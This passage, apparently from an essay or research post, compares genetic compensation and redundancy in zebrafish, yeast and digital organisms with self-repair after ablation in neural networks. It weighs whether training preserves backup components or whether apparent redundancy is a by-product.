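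Wilke and Adami (2003) explain that at high mutation rates, selection acts on a cloud of related mutants rather than on single individuals. A population can therefore raise its average fitness by becoming more robust to mutation, even if its members reproduce more slowly.

The nearest counterpart in training to natural selection for robustness to mutation is the idea that gradient noise favours flat minima. Models trained at higher learning rates do tolerate having their weights rounded better, but rounding changes many weights slightly, whereas a mutation can disable a whole gene.

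Mutations also hit idle genes as well as active ones, whereas gradient noise never disturbs a completely dormant backup, because the backup's weights have a gradient of zero on every batch of text. But the noise doesn't favour keeping the backup either. So there is some evidence that noise makes networks more tolerant of small changes, but little that it gives them backups.

### What sets off compensation

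When an organism loses a gene, related genes sometimes become more active. In *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019) studied zebrafish and mouse cells with mutations that disable a gene but still let the cell copy it into messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule from which cells make proteins. Cells detect and destroy many of these faulty copies, and the researchers found that this destruction, rather than the missing protein, triggered the increased activity.

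El-Brolosy and colleagues tested the trigger in several ways:

- They supplied normal mRNA for the missing protein. The related genes remained more active, so the lack of protein wasn't the cause.
- They disabled part of the machinery that destroys faulty mRNA. The compensation weakened or disappeared.
- They injected RNA that breaks down quickly into normal zebrafish embryos. Related genes became more active even though no gene was missing.
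- They deleted the whole gene, or the stretch of DNA that starts the copying, so that cells made no mRNA from it. In most cases the related genes didn't respond.

Mutants missing an entire gene often fared worse than those with a milder mutation. Zebrafish without the *egfl7* gene had marked defects in their blood vessels, while fish with a milder mutation in it looked normal because compensation hid what the gene does. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2019) also traced compensation in zebrafish to faulty mRNA.

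Such compensation occurs in only some kinds of cell. *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay* reports that related genes compensated in human cells at an early stage of becoming neurons, but not at a later stage or in the adult zebrafish brain.

How a researcher removes a gene affects how much the cell compensates, just as zero ablation and resample ablation can produce different amounts of self-repair in a network. In both cases, the rest of the system may be reacting to a side effect of the removal, which is broken mRNA in cells and can be a residual stream with a smaller norm in a transformer. But natural mutations also produce broken mRNA, so selection could have shaped the cell's reaction to it, whereas training without dropout includes nothing like an ablated head.

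El-Brolosy and colleagues also mention a third form of recovery: fast-growing organisms such as yeast can acquire new mutations that make up for the loss. This resembles retraining a pruned network, because the repair wasn't available when the part was removed. Turco and colleagues checked how often such mutations mislead researchers about what a deleted gene does, and estimated that they raise that risk by at most 3%.

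### Where the comparison fails

Natural selection works on a population, so a lineage that survives damage can replace one that doesn't, even if the two are equally successful when undamaged. Training usually updates a single network, and the ability to survive damage that hasn't happened does not lower its loss.

Engineers select between networks when they compare training runs and reuse the recipe that worked best. But they generally choose by loss, test scores and cost, so this selection favours robustness to ablation only if that robustness comes with better performance.

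Fragility can also be useful when there are many individuals. The gene p53, for example, can make a damaged cell destroy itself, which protects the body from cancer. A network has no spare copies of itself to make it worthwhile for a damaged part to shut down.

Weights also don't mutate at random as genes do. A broken gene usually stays broken in an organism's descendants, so a backup can be useful for many generations. But if a training step damages a useful component, the loss rises and the next steps tend to repair it. A backup would therefore matter for a much shorter time, unless the damage left the component with no gradient.

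The largest difference is in prior exposure to ablation. Yeast cells have always had to survive mutations that disable genes, so a deletion experiment imitates something that happens in nature. Rushing and Nanda point out that language models never learned to respond sensibly to ablation. Dropout narrows this difference, but only in models that still use it.

### Reserves or by-products

On one reading of the evidence, training preserves redundancy much as natural selection does. In the digital organisms, frequent damage can favour robustness even when robustness slows reproduction, and dropout has a similar effect on small networks. Some duplicate genes are also old enough that recent accidents are unlikely to explain all redundancy.

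The other interpretation is that most apparent backups, in both organisms and networks, are by-products. Most yeast genes that seem spare in rich medium have an effect under some other condition. A gene or attention head that exists for one job may be able to do another, and the way a researcher removes a part can trigger compensation. In networks, normalization and reduced opposition between layers can restore much of a lost logit without any backup component.

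Both readings can be right about different parts, since selection can preserve a gene for one function while its value as a backup adds to the benefit. The disagreement is about whether robustness is ever the reason a part survives. In digital organisms it clearly can be, because changing only the mutation rate changed which program won. Dropout experiments come close to showing the same for small networks. No comparable experiment exists for large language models trained without dropout, so the by-product reading currently explains their behaviour with fewer assumptions. That reading would become less plausible if such models turned out to contain working backups that had no other use on the training text.
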